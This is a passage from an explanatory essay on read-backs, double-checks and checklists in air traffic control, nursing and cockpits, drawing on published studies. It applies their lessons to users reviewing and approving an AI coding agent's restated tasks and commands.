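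Accuracy on a test like this is a poor guide to false alarms in real traffic, where nearly all read-backs are correct. If 1% of 10,000 read-backs were wrong and a monitor flagged 5% of the correct ones, it would raise 495 false alarms and at most 100 real ones, a ratio about as bad as the 2017 prototype's. Chang and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether a system is ready for service.

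In their results, language models were fairly good at spotting a wrong value or call sign. They did worse when the pilot left out a condition, for instance by reading back "climb FL250" after an instruction to reach that level before a certain point. This read-back repeats most of the instruction but would allow the pilot to reach FL250 after that point.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model checks another. A small classifier first labels the read-back as correct, incorrect, incomplete and so on. A larger language model then receives this label along with similar examples, infers what each speaker meant, and confirms or changes the label. The system labelled 91% of 1,140 exchanges correctly. The exchanges came from Chinese radio traffic, and the researchers made the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones.

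This is a primed check, because the language model is given the classifier's answer before it starts. The language model still disagreed at times. In one exchange, the classifier accepted "30" as a read-back of heading 330 and the language model rejected it. The classifier alone recognised 194 of the 268 incorrect read-backs. Adding the language model raised this to 244, but made a net four more mistakes elsewhere. Without the classifier's labels, accuracy fell to 74%. A second checker can evidently benefit from seeing the first answer if it also has to work through the evidence, at least when both checkers are machines with different strengths.

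Deng and colleagues used transcripts that trained controllers had typed from recordings. A live monitor has to work from the audio, and in 2021 Helmke and colleagues reported that speech recognition got at least 8% of words wrong on real radio traffic. A single wrong word can make a correct read-back look like an error, or hide a real error.

### When an agent restates its task

Pilots read back an instruction in nearly the same words because the radio may have garbled it. An agent receives the user's typed words exactly, so repeating them shows only that they arrived. The agent may still have misinterpreted them, so its restatement should explain how it understood the instruction.

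Suppose the programmer from the first section types "clear out the old test accounts". If the agent replies "I will clear out the old test accounts", she learns nothing. If it replies "I will delete the 1,140 accounts in the live customer database that nobody has used since January", she can see that it has chosen the wrong database. The second reply is useful because it fills in details her instruction left open, such as which database, how many records and what "old" means. Those details correspond to the noun missing from "leaving 310 for 270".

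She should look especially for missing conditions. If she asked the agent to delete the accounts after the backup finishes, a restatement that omits the backup will read almost the same. Chang and colleagues also had language models break 500 real controllers' instructions into their parts. On average, four models reproduced only 19% of conditions exactly, and 54% when the prompt included rules and worked examples. Exact matching is a strict test, and stronger models would do better, but a reader who expects a correct restatement is likely to miss a dropped condition.

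Errors are harder to catch in a long plan. The limit of four instructions per transmission protects a pilot's memory, so the number doesn't carry over to a programmer, who can reread a plan on her screen. Cardosi and colleagues expected written messages to help pilots for the same reason, but warned that people can still misread them. A twenty-step plan has twenty places where an error could be, and the programmer will probably skim most of them.

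Restating an instruction does little to catch a mistake in the instruction itself. If the programmer names the live database when she means the test copy, the agent can restate her instruction perfectly and she may approve it. This is a type II error, and she is as poorly placed to notice it as the controller who thought he had said 280. Her best chance of catching it is to compare the restatement with something she didn't write at the same time, such as the original clean-up ticket. The agent can help by stating a consequence she would not expect, for example that 900 of the accounts belong to paying customers.

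A correct restatement also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it said. In aviation, controllers can use radar to catch errors they missed in a read-back. On the tower tapes, one pilot read back a heading of 120 degrees instead of 135, and the controller missed the error but later saw the aircraft off course and corrected it. An aircraft turns slowly enough to allow this, but an agent's command can finish before anyone reacts, as happened at PocketOS, so a user who has approved a plan still needs a check on the command itself. Researchers have begun to measure how often users reject the plans that agents propose.

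When an agent is unsure what the user means, it should ask instead of restating its best guess. Cardosi and colleagues likewise tell pilots never to read back a clearance they are unsure of in the hope that the controller will correct it. If the agent restates a guess, the user has to find any error herself. A question such as "Do you mean the live database or the test copy?" shows her exactly where to look. But answering takes time, and users would soon ignore an agent that asks about everything, as controllers ignore a monitor with too many false alarms.

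## Checking by a second person

A read-back happens before the work is done, so it can't catch a nurse who then fills the syringe wrongly or an agent that then writes the wrong command. Someone has to inspect the work itself to catch those errors. In many hospitals, a second nurse checks a medicine before the patient gets it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, dates the practice to the United States in the 1960s and says that hospitals borrowed the engineering idea of redundancy, but nobody tested whether it reduced errors on the wards. Researchers have since tested these checks repeatedly, and medication is now the best-measured case of one person checking another.

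### One dose, checked two ways

Suppose a doctor orders 180 milligrams of liquid paracetamol for a small child, and the ward stocks it in two strengths. The nurse works out the volume for the weaker one, 7.5 millilitres, but draws it from the stronger bottle. The syringe now holds 375 milligrams, about twice the ordered dose.

In an independent check, a second nurse reads the doctor's order and the label on the bottle, and works out that 180 milligrams of this liquid is 3.6 millilitres. She looks at the syringe only after that, and sees that the volumes don't match. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Paracetamol, 180 milligrams, that's 7.5 mils, can you check it?" The second nurse sees a paracetamol bottle and 7.5 millilitres of liquid, as she expects, and signs.

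The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices says in its 2019 guidance, *Independent Double Checks*, that even independent checks are often less successful at catching errors that the surroundings make more likely. If two bottles look alike, for example, the second nurse may also mistake the stronger liquid for the weaker one. In a 2016 survey cited in the guidance, only a quarter of practitioners thought it essential that the second person check independently, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

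### What nurses do on the wards

In 2016 Westbrook and her team followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the records with the patients' charts. Apart from wrong timing, any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error.

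The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Its policy, which included a flow chart, barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check. Nurses followed the policy for 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse primed the other by sharing details on at least one step, and for the remaining 6.5% the nurses left the check incomplete or skipped it.

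The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses double-checked and 71 when they didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and settings, the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (the odds ratio). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so primed checks may have cut the odds of an error by as much as a third or raised them by as much as a fifth. The range is wide because so few doses went without a double-check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

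For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, the nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, seven of them independently. The observers found 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. The odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95, and wrong-dose errors accounted for most of the difference.

Nurses' choice of when to double-check may explain this result. When the check was optional, they were more likely to do it if they weren't doing something else at the same time, and a nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to measure carefully. She might have made fewer errors even without a check. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and other things they could record, but they could not record how careful a nurse was or how rushed she felt. However, the checks may have done more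 good than the figures suggest, because nurses in their first two years chose them more often, and nurses presumably asked for help with doses they found difficult.

A real benefit is also plausible, even though nearly all of these checks were primed. A nurse who says "I'm not sure about this one" primes her colleague to look for an error, while one who says "that's 7.5 mils, can you check it?" primes him to agree. Only random assignment could distinguish between these explanations.

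*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that interruptions, high workload, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the dose carried little risk all contributed to nurses cutting checks short. The step that most needs a second person's judgement may also be the one nurses most often leave unchecked. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

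### The dispute over earlier trials

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. Half the pairs gave insulin, which their hospital required two nurses to check, and the other half gave the sedative midazolam, which one nurse could check alone. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. All the double-checking pairs caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs.

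These gains are larger than even two independent checkers should achieve. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent nurses should catch about 17%, but the pairs caught 33%. For the wrong vial, two independent nurses should catch 79%, and the pairs caught 100%. With so few pairs, this could be due to chance, but the choice of drugs may also have inflated the difference. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may take more care with it whatever the rules require. Independent checks caught the wrong dose more often than primed ones did. Some second nurses made things worse by reassuring a colleague who had rightly voiced a doubt.

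Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, including Westbrook, reviewed this trial and 12 other studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They rated only three of the studies as good, and none of the 13 had measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

These errors are hard to count. In the largest study in the review, an Australian trial from 1992, three wards for elderly patients gave 129,234 doses under a rota of single and double checks. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. But the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and the observers in Sydney later found more than a hundred times as many errors per dose. The Sydney definition of an error was probably broader and the patients were different, but the older trial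 must have missed many errors. In a later trial of insulin injections, researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-checking group and from patients' charts in the other group. People under-report their own errors, so this comparison favoured double-checking.

ISMP replied within weeks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, objecting that most of the studies had not separated independent from primed checks, and that few had tested checks on only the most dangerous drugs, for which ISMP recommends them. Both points are fair. ISMP also writes that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double-checking, which is too generous. One of the seven covered 12 rural US hospitals, where nine of the ten errors that arose under double checks reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 under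 single checks. These numbers are tiny, but they hardly support double-checking.

The two sides even read the trial by Douglass and colleagues differently. ISMP lists it as a success for double-checking, while Koyama and colleagues list it as showing no significant association. That is presumably because the odds ratio for the wrong dose, 5.0, has a confidence interval that includes 1 (0.90 to 27.74).

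ISMP's case also rests on an optimistic claim that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. The 95% figure comes from two studies of pharmacy work. ISMP's guidance also lists a catch rate of 58% for drug errors in anaesthesia. For wrong-patient errors, it lists rates of 15% when nurses used an ordinary checklist and 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

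### The 2026 trial

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published the kind of trial that both sides had called for. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. In every simulation the nurses prepared some sets of medicines under single-checking and others under independent double-checking, with the order and the sets assigned at random. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

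Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors under single-checking and 77.7% under independent double-checking. After statistical adjustment, double-checking caught 11% more errors (interval 1% to 21%). It also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, with a plausible range of two to eight minutes.

The benefit of a second nurse depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years of clinical work caught 63.2% of errors when one checked and 82.5% when two did. Among less experienced nurses, the rates were 73.0% with one nurse and 67.0% with two, a difference small enough to be chance. Westbrook notes that early-career nurses caught significantly more errors than experienced nurses when each checked alone, so the experienced nurses gained more partly because they started lower.

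All of these rates probably overstate how well nurses catch errors on a ward. The trial gave nurses more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, and they knew they were in a simulation. Serious drug errors are much rarer at the bedside, which probably makes them easier to miss.

### How dependent the nurses were

The trial's published rates can be used to try out the nuclear handbook's dependence model. The predictions below are calculated from those rates with the handbook's formulas and are not results of the trial. They assume that both members of a pair are equally good.

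| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Caught by the pair | Prediction if independent | Prediction with moderate dependence | Prediction with high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 74.8% |
| Early-career | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 89.9% | 82.9% |

For all the nurses together, the result is almost exactly what high dependence predicts. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors and a pair missed 22.3%, so the second nurse in effect caught about a third of what one nurse would have missed, far less than 95%. The independent engineer in the earlier example caught 21 of the 30 errors that the programmer missed, but an engineer as dependent as these nurses would catch about ten.

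The match is this close partly by luck. The interval for the pairs' catch rate runs from 72.9% to 81.9%, which is consistent with dependence anywhere from somewhat below the "high" level to well above it. If the adjusted gain of 11% is the better estimate, the pairs caught only about 74%, and the dependence was stronger than the match suggests.

The average also combines two groups with different results. The experienced pairs did about as well as moderate dependence predicts, and the interval around their result just reaches the result predicted for full independence. The early-career pairs did worse than the model predicts even under complete dependence, when a pair should catch the same 73.0% as one nurse. Unless the difference is due to chance, at least one nurse in these pairs must have checked less well in company than alone. Chance is a real possibility because the adjusted figures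 show a gap of only 2%.

### Whether people slacken when someone else will check

To look for social loafing, the trial's team compared how many errors nurses caught when checking alone with how many they caught as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26% more alone. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught roughly 58% as first checkers, and their partners then raised the pair's total to 67%. The second check helped these nurses, but it mostly made up for a weaker first check.

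Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This figure must refer to each nurse individually, because pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone. The lower rate does not prove that nurses tried less hard in pairs, since they may, for instance, have felt hurried by a waiting colleague.

In a laboratory study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 117 people looked for a letter E hidden in blurred images that imitated mammograms. They could sharpen only a small patch at a time with the mouse, which let the software measure their effort by recording how much of each image they examined and for how long. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

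In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither put in less effort than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that two independent solo inspectors should find. The paired inspectors had little opportunity to become dependent, because they never interacted and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The experiment therefore tested loafing fairly, but it is weak evidence of what happens when two colleagues talk.

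In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed a colleague had made, one on every E in the first three quarters of the images. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. Much of the gap between the first and second inspectors seems to come from the first inspectors, who may have worked harder because they knew someone would see their marks. The last quarter of the images had letters to find but no marks. The second inspectors found 34% of these letters and solo inspectors found 36%, which was also not a significant difference.

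Other experiments that Cymek reviews found clearer loafing, mostly when the second checker could see that the first was good. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a simulated chemical plant, second checkers did less checking of their own when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that people who shared the monitoring of an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when they expected individual feedback.

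The early-career nurses don't fit this pattern well, because they checked independently and still caught fewer errors as first checkers. Perhaps working with another nurse has more effect than sharing a task with a stranger behind a partition, as Cymek's participants did. An engineer who approves commands after a trusted colleague is more like the second inspector who can see the marks, so the laboratory results give more reason to expect loafing from that engineer.

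### Whether to require the check at all

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. In the Sydney study, each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time on average, or about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. That figure excludes the time nurses spent looking for a colleague and the interruption to the colleague's work.

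Some hospitals have stopped requiring double checks. Westbrook cites a 2024 study of a US children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay. A cancer centre in Singapore ended mandatory checks after they had become what staff called a "ritualistic chant". It recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. Neither result rules out a small increase in serious errors. The Singapore count came from incident reports, which miss most errors. Koyama and colleagues estimate that about 1% to 4% of administration errors cause actual harm, so even thousands of patients may be too few to show a change in harm.

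ISMP partly shares this position. It also opposes double-checking every drug, or even every high-risk drug, and prefers barcode scanning and automatic limits where those are enough. The two sides still disagree about whether hospitals should require an independent check for the few most dangerous drugs. The 2026 trial supports ISMP's view that such a check catches more errors on average. But nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward, which supports Westbrook's doubt that nurses can do them in practice. British researchers are now studying how wards could give up the practice. Their feasibility study, SAM-I, is listed in the ISRCTN trial registry and received ethics approval in June 2026.

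### Second checks in nuclear plants and software

Nuclear operators have precise definitions for these checks. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) distinguishes peer-checking, in which two people stand together and agree on an action before one of them takes it, from independent verification, in which the second person inspects the result later, away from the first. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how well either works. At a UK nuclear site they reviewed, two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and operators had also come to take the independent checks less seriously.

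Software firms have better data on checking because other people later find many of the defects that checkers miss. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM system in which people inspecting the code found 82% of all discovered defects, or 38 per thousand lines. Automated tests of individual parts found 8 per thousand lines.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the number of reviewers inspecting a commercial product while professional developers were writing it. For each of 88 inspections, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Two reviewers were more effective than one, but four were no more effective than two.

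Two separate teams inspected some of the code, and they found few defects in common. Dependence, where reviewers miss the same defects, is therefore a less convincing explanation for why four reviewers showed no gain over two. Each member of a larger team may have put in less effort, or 88 inspections may have been too few to reveal a modest gain, but the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

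*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* also reports that Porter's group found reviewers' expertise to be the best predictor of the number of defects found, while changes to the process had almost no effect. In the nurses' trial, experience made a difference only when two people checked. Both findings are weak evidence about reviewing agents' commands, which few people have yet done for long. But they give a firm some reason to prefer a second reviewer who knows the database well to a third reviewer.

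## Challenge-and-response checklists and cockpit monitoring

A second engineer who knows the database well still has to decide what to look at. Airlines decide much of this for their pilots in advance. A printed checklist names each item to inspect, and the flight manual specifies what the monitoring pilot should call out and when. Researchers have ridden in cockpits to see how closely crews follow these procedures and how often they catch each other's mistakes.

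### How a checklist item should work

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, observed 42 crews of one US airline on 72 flights without telling them what the study was about, and interviewed pilots from seven airlines. They describe two ways of using a checklist. With a do-list, one pilot reads out each item and the other then sets it. With a challenge-and-response checklist, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to verify the most important items. This gives the crew two chances to get each listed item right, and both pilots take part in the second.

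For example, one pilot sets the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed, to 15 degrees for takeoff. Later the other pilot reads out "Flaps", both look at the handle and the indicator, and the first pilot answers "fifteen". Degani and Wiener think "challenge-verification-response" would be a better name for this, since the pilots are supposed to look before anyone answers. But the spoken exchange sounds the same whether or not they look.

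Like the FAA, they recommend answering a checklist item with the actual value, which requires the pilot to read it. In one incident report, a tired crew had left the autopilot speed and the markers on the airspeed dials set for the previous landing. When they reached that item on the checklist, the pilots saw the markers in a familiar pattern, and one answered "checked and set". The pilots noticed the mistake during the takeoff run.

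Another pilot missed the fuel item because the aircraft was still waiting for fuel when the crew ran the checklist. He glanced at the gauges while taxiing and they looked "about right", but at cruising altitude he realised they were not. Degani and Wiener also advise pilots to touch each control as they check it, because this keeps their eyes from wandering.

### Answering from memory

On the flights Degani and Wiener watched, the flying pilot often gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the challenge, without looking, especially when busy before landing. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, so only one person could have verified anything. Some pilots read out several items at once and got several answers back. Others left the card in its slot and recited the list, and a few touched the card before reciting. Nearly all the pilots they interviewed agreed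 that checklists often became automatic, and some called this "sing-song".

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed just after takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps. On the cockpit recording, the challenge, "flaps", and the response the checklist called for, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", are less than a second apart, which left little time to check the flaps. An alarm that should have warned the crew also failed.

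Answering with a value didn't help the Delta pilot, because he expected to say "fifteen" and could do so without looking. Asking for a value works better when the pilot can't know it in advance, as with the amount of fuel on board.

Pilots also lose their place when a controller or a mechanic interrupts, because a paper list has no marker to show where they stopped. Degani and Wiener therefore advise putting the most critical items first, before interruptions build up, and ending each list with a line that announces its completion. In the nuclear handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate that ticking off items reduces the chance of omitting one from 10 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. But they also found plant operators who carried out several steps and then ticked them all at once, so a tick is weak evidence that the item was checked.

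Making checklists shorter solves only part of the problem. One airline's DC-9 checklist had 81 items for starting the engines, taxiing and taking off. Its pilots worried about poor discipline on short routes, where a crew may go through the lists up to ten times a day. But a drawback of short lists is that they are easier to memorise. At an airline with a very short list, two of six Boeing 757 crews skipped every airborne checklist on one flight. Degani and Wiener think the short list contributed, as did the short flight at the end of a working day.

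### Sixty flights with an observer

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how often pilots caught such lapses. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit at three airlines, one of which accounted for only two flights. He recorded every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. Dismukes and Berman use the word "deviation" instead of "error" because some deviations were sensible. For example, a pilot who is talking to a controller may be right to delay a routine callout.

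Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from one to 38. Pilots had many opportunities to deviate (one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses), and Dismukes and Berman estimate that they did so on well under 1% of them. They sorted the deviations into checklist use, monitoring and "primary procedures", which covers operating the aircraft, planning, and coordinating within the crew and with controllers.

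| Deviation | Number | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary procedures** | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| System configured wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Approach continued outside the airline's limits | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| **Checklists** | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 | 16% |
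| Items set while reading the list instead of beforehand | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Checklist recited from memory | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| **Monitoring** | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Not watching the aircraft | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| **All deviations** | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Someone caught, or at least mentioned, only 161 of the deviations, or 18%. The two pilots caught only 129, or 14% of all deviations, while controllers caught 17 and Berman himself pointed out 11.

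The three main rates measure different things. The 35% for primary procedures is closest to a catch rate in the usual sense, because checklists and monitoring exist to find such mistakes. The 14% and the 6% show how often someone noticed that a check had gone wrong. To catch an omitted verification, for instance, a pilot has to notice that a colleague did not look at something.

### How far to trust the 18%

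Many of the deviations were trivial. In 137 cases, the monitoring pilot omitted the callout "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off, or made it late. But excluding all 211 late or missing callouts raises the overall catch rate only to 22%, so callouts alone do not explain the low rate.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of the deviations on 31 of the flights. They found that 89% had no discernible outcome except a slightly weaker safeguard. Another 8.5% left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or a wrongly set system. The 89% doesn't show that the skipped checks were useless, because skipping a check does no harm when the setting is already right, and it nearly always is.

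Other studies found higher catch rates. Dismukes and Berman cite an audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63%. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) reports that crews failed to detect 64% of unintentional errors on more than 2,000 audited flights. That is also a catch rate of 36%, but the two audits used the same method and may have included some of the same flights. Dismukes and Berman think their rate is lower partly because they counted very minor deviations and because a simulator doesn't fully reproduce the pressures of a working day. A catch rate of about a third seems a fair estimate for operating errors on ordinary flights, since it fits both the audits and the 35% for primary procedures.

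The study also depends on one observer's notes. Nobody else recorded the same flights, so Dismukes and Berman could not test his reliability. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, was sometimes busy writing, and recorded more checklist and primary procedure deviations in the aircraft he knew best. He also couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. This matters because captains who were monitoring caught more than twice as large a share of the flying pilot's deviations as first officers did, and some first officers may have noticed deviations without mentioning them.

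### Why checks fail without anyone noticing

Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations, which they call "somewhat speculative" because they did not interview the crews. A pilot may answer from memory of setting the switch a minute ago, or even on an earlier flight. Some airline manuals don't make clear whether the pilot has to look again. Many people also find it wasteful to check something twice in a row, which may be why crews in 48 cases skipped some or all of the initial set-up and set the items as they read the list. That saves time but removes one of the two chances to get the setting right.

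A pilot can also look straight at a switch and see the setting he expects instead of the actual one. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe a captain who answered "On" while looking at a switch that was off. Another captain answered "Closed" to the challenge "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Pointing at the item being checked would probably have helped the second captain more than the first, who was already looking at the switch.

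Nurses seem to have the same difficulty. In the simulated emergencies in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have corrected 29 drug errors when they did their double-check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the error.

The worst example in aviation is the Helios Airways Boeing 737 that left Cyprus in August 2005 with its cabin pressure control on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The crew missed this during their preparations and on two checklists, and passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people aboard died. Berman and Dismukes imagine how it might have happened. The captain hears "Pressurization?", looks at a different control on the same panel and answers "Set". After takeoff he remembers seeing the pressure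 gauge move, and answers "Checked". Nobody can confirm this version, but Berman saw something similar on one of his 60 flights. A first officer forgot to put the pressurization system into flight mode, and the crew didn't notice during two checklists that covered the same panel.

A pilot who handles the controls badly feels it at once, but when he answers a checklist item without looking, usually nothing happens, because the switch was already set correctly. He can do this for years and still believe that he checks carefully. Sumwalt and colleagues add that airlines reward other work more than monitoring. If a first officer delays entering the takeoff data so that he can watch the taxi route, his captain may notice only that the data is late.

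Crews notice a missing check when someone is waiting for it. In ten of the 13 cases where a pilot failed to call for a checklist, the other pilot caught the omission and suggested running it. Callouts also make monitoring audible, and Sumwalt and colleagues suggest that pilots who often miss the "1,000 feet to go" callout should suspect that they aren't watching the aircraft closely enough.

However, an automatic chime sounds at about the same height, and pilots often made the callout only after hearing it. A callout made after the chime does not show that anyone was watching the altimeter. If the crew has programmed the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it may not make the callout.

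### Errors a checklist can and cannot find

A checklist item can only direct the checker to a specific thing to inspect, so it helps most when the error is visible in that thing. In a simulation at a Toronto hospital, ten chemotherapy nurses each checked 14 drug pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed. They used the unit's existing checklist for half the pumps and a revised one for the other half.

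Both checklists had the nurse copy the settings from the pump's screen onto the form, which required her to read each number. Nurses caught 90% of the wrong settings with the old checklist and 80% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The old checklist mentioned the patient's armband only in the instructions at the top, while the new one had a separate item for comparing the name and record number on the armband with the drug label. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with the old checklist and 80% with the new one, the same rates that ISMP's guidance lists. Both checklists also told nurses to compare the label with the doctor's order, without specifying which details. Nurses caught 45% of mismatches between the label and the order with the old checklist and 60% with the new one.

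Some of the planted errors required judgement because the pump, the label and the order all agreed, but the order was wrong for the patient. The new checklist had a large "STOP!" and a question about whether the order made sense, given everything the nurse knew. Nurses caught none of the 30 errors of this kind with either checklist. To find one, they had to compare the order with what they knew about chemotherapy, and the form gave no guidance on where to start. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to switch to this kind of thinking in the middle of a mechanical task, and suggest doing the two separately.

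With only ten nurses, the exact percentages are uncertain, and the errors that required judgement may have been harder. The nurses also encountered far more errors than they would in a normal week. Still, the specific item about the armband made a large difference, while a general appeal to think had no measurable effect.

Even specific checklist items don't help if people skip them. In the hospital exercise described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff had seven items to double-check when giving an opioid, and the median participant checked one. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

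### An approval that takes one click

Suppose the programmer's agent asks to run its deletion, and the permission prompt has a button marked "Approve". Clicking it is like answering "checked". She gives the same answer whether she has read the name of the database, skimmed the agent's description or clicked while thinking about something else. The log records only the approval, so her firm can't tell from it how carefully she checks. She may not know either, because the command was probably harmless and a careless approval would have caused no problem.

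Unlike a pilot, she did not set the command up herself, so she has no memory of doing it correctly. But she may remember approving similar commands, all on the test database, and misread "live" in the prompt as "test", just as the captain looked at the switch and wrongly answered "On".

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews caught about half of the wrongly configured systems partly because such errors tend to become easy to notice. On one flight, the captain forgot to switch on the engine ignition, and the first officer noticed just as the aircraft entered the clouds. If an AI agent deletes the wrong records, the error may not become easy to notice until the records are gone.

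The prompt could instead ask her for a value, such as the number of records the command will delete. If she expects about 40 test accounts and finds 1,140 records, she has a reason to stop. This would probably catch more errors, provided that she has to look the number up, because she can copy a number displayed just above the box without thinking. The number should come from the database itself, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may report the wrong one. The database's name would be a poor choice if it is nearly always the same, because she would soon type it from habit, much as the Delta pilot said "fifteen".

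Looking up a number takes longer than clicking, and a programmer who had to do it for every command would look for shortcuts, as the pilots with the 81-item checklist may have done. The lookup makes more sense for the few commands that nobody can undo. It also won't show whether the deletion is a good idea. The command could delete exactly the 40 accounts she expected and still be a mistake because a colleague needs them for an audit. The chemotherapy nurses missed all the errors of this kind, so she would do better to settle whether the deletion is a good idea before the agent starts than to rely on a warning in the prompt.

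## Authority gradients: why people who see an error stay silent

To stop an error, a monitoring pilot has to notice it, trust her own judgement over her colleague's, speak up, and get the colleague to act. A check can fail at any of these steps, and the remedies differ. A clearer display helps a pilot who hasn't noticed the error, but not one who has noticed it and is afraid to mention it.

### A refused go-around

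The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) describes an Empire Airlines cargo flight that was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in freezing drizzle early on 27 January 2009, with the first officer flying. When she called for the flaps, they extended partway on one wing and not at all on the other. Both pilots had learned to respond to a flap problem with a go-around (abandoning the approach and climbing away). Instead, the captain tried to fix the flaps without telling her his plan, and neither pilot adequately monitored the airspeed.

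The controls began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. The first officer, who was flying, knew that this also called for a go-around. The airline's handbook told the flying pilot to call out "go around" and begin one, so she did not need permission. Instead, she asked the captain, "should I go around?" He said no, and soon took over the controls. An automatic voice warned him to pull up, but he took another 17 seconds to apply full power, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. Both pilots survived.

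The first officer told investigators that asking was her way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". When the captain refused, she assumed he had a good reason. She was still worried after he took the controls and felt she should have spoken again, but did not know why she hadn't.

The captain had nearly 14,000 hours of flying experience, while the first officer had about 2,100, only 130 of them in that type of aircraft. His colleagues called him a "guru", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB concluded that the steep authority gradient and her minimal training in assertiveness probably explained her silence. But it gave the probable cause of the crash as the crew's failure to monitor and maintain a safe airspeed, rather than her silence, so she had also missed part of the problem.

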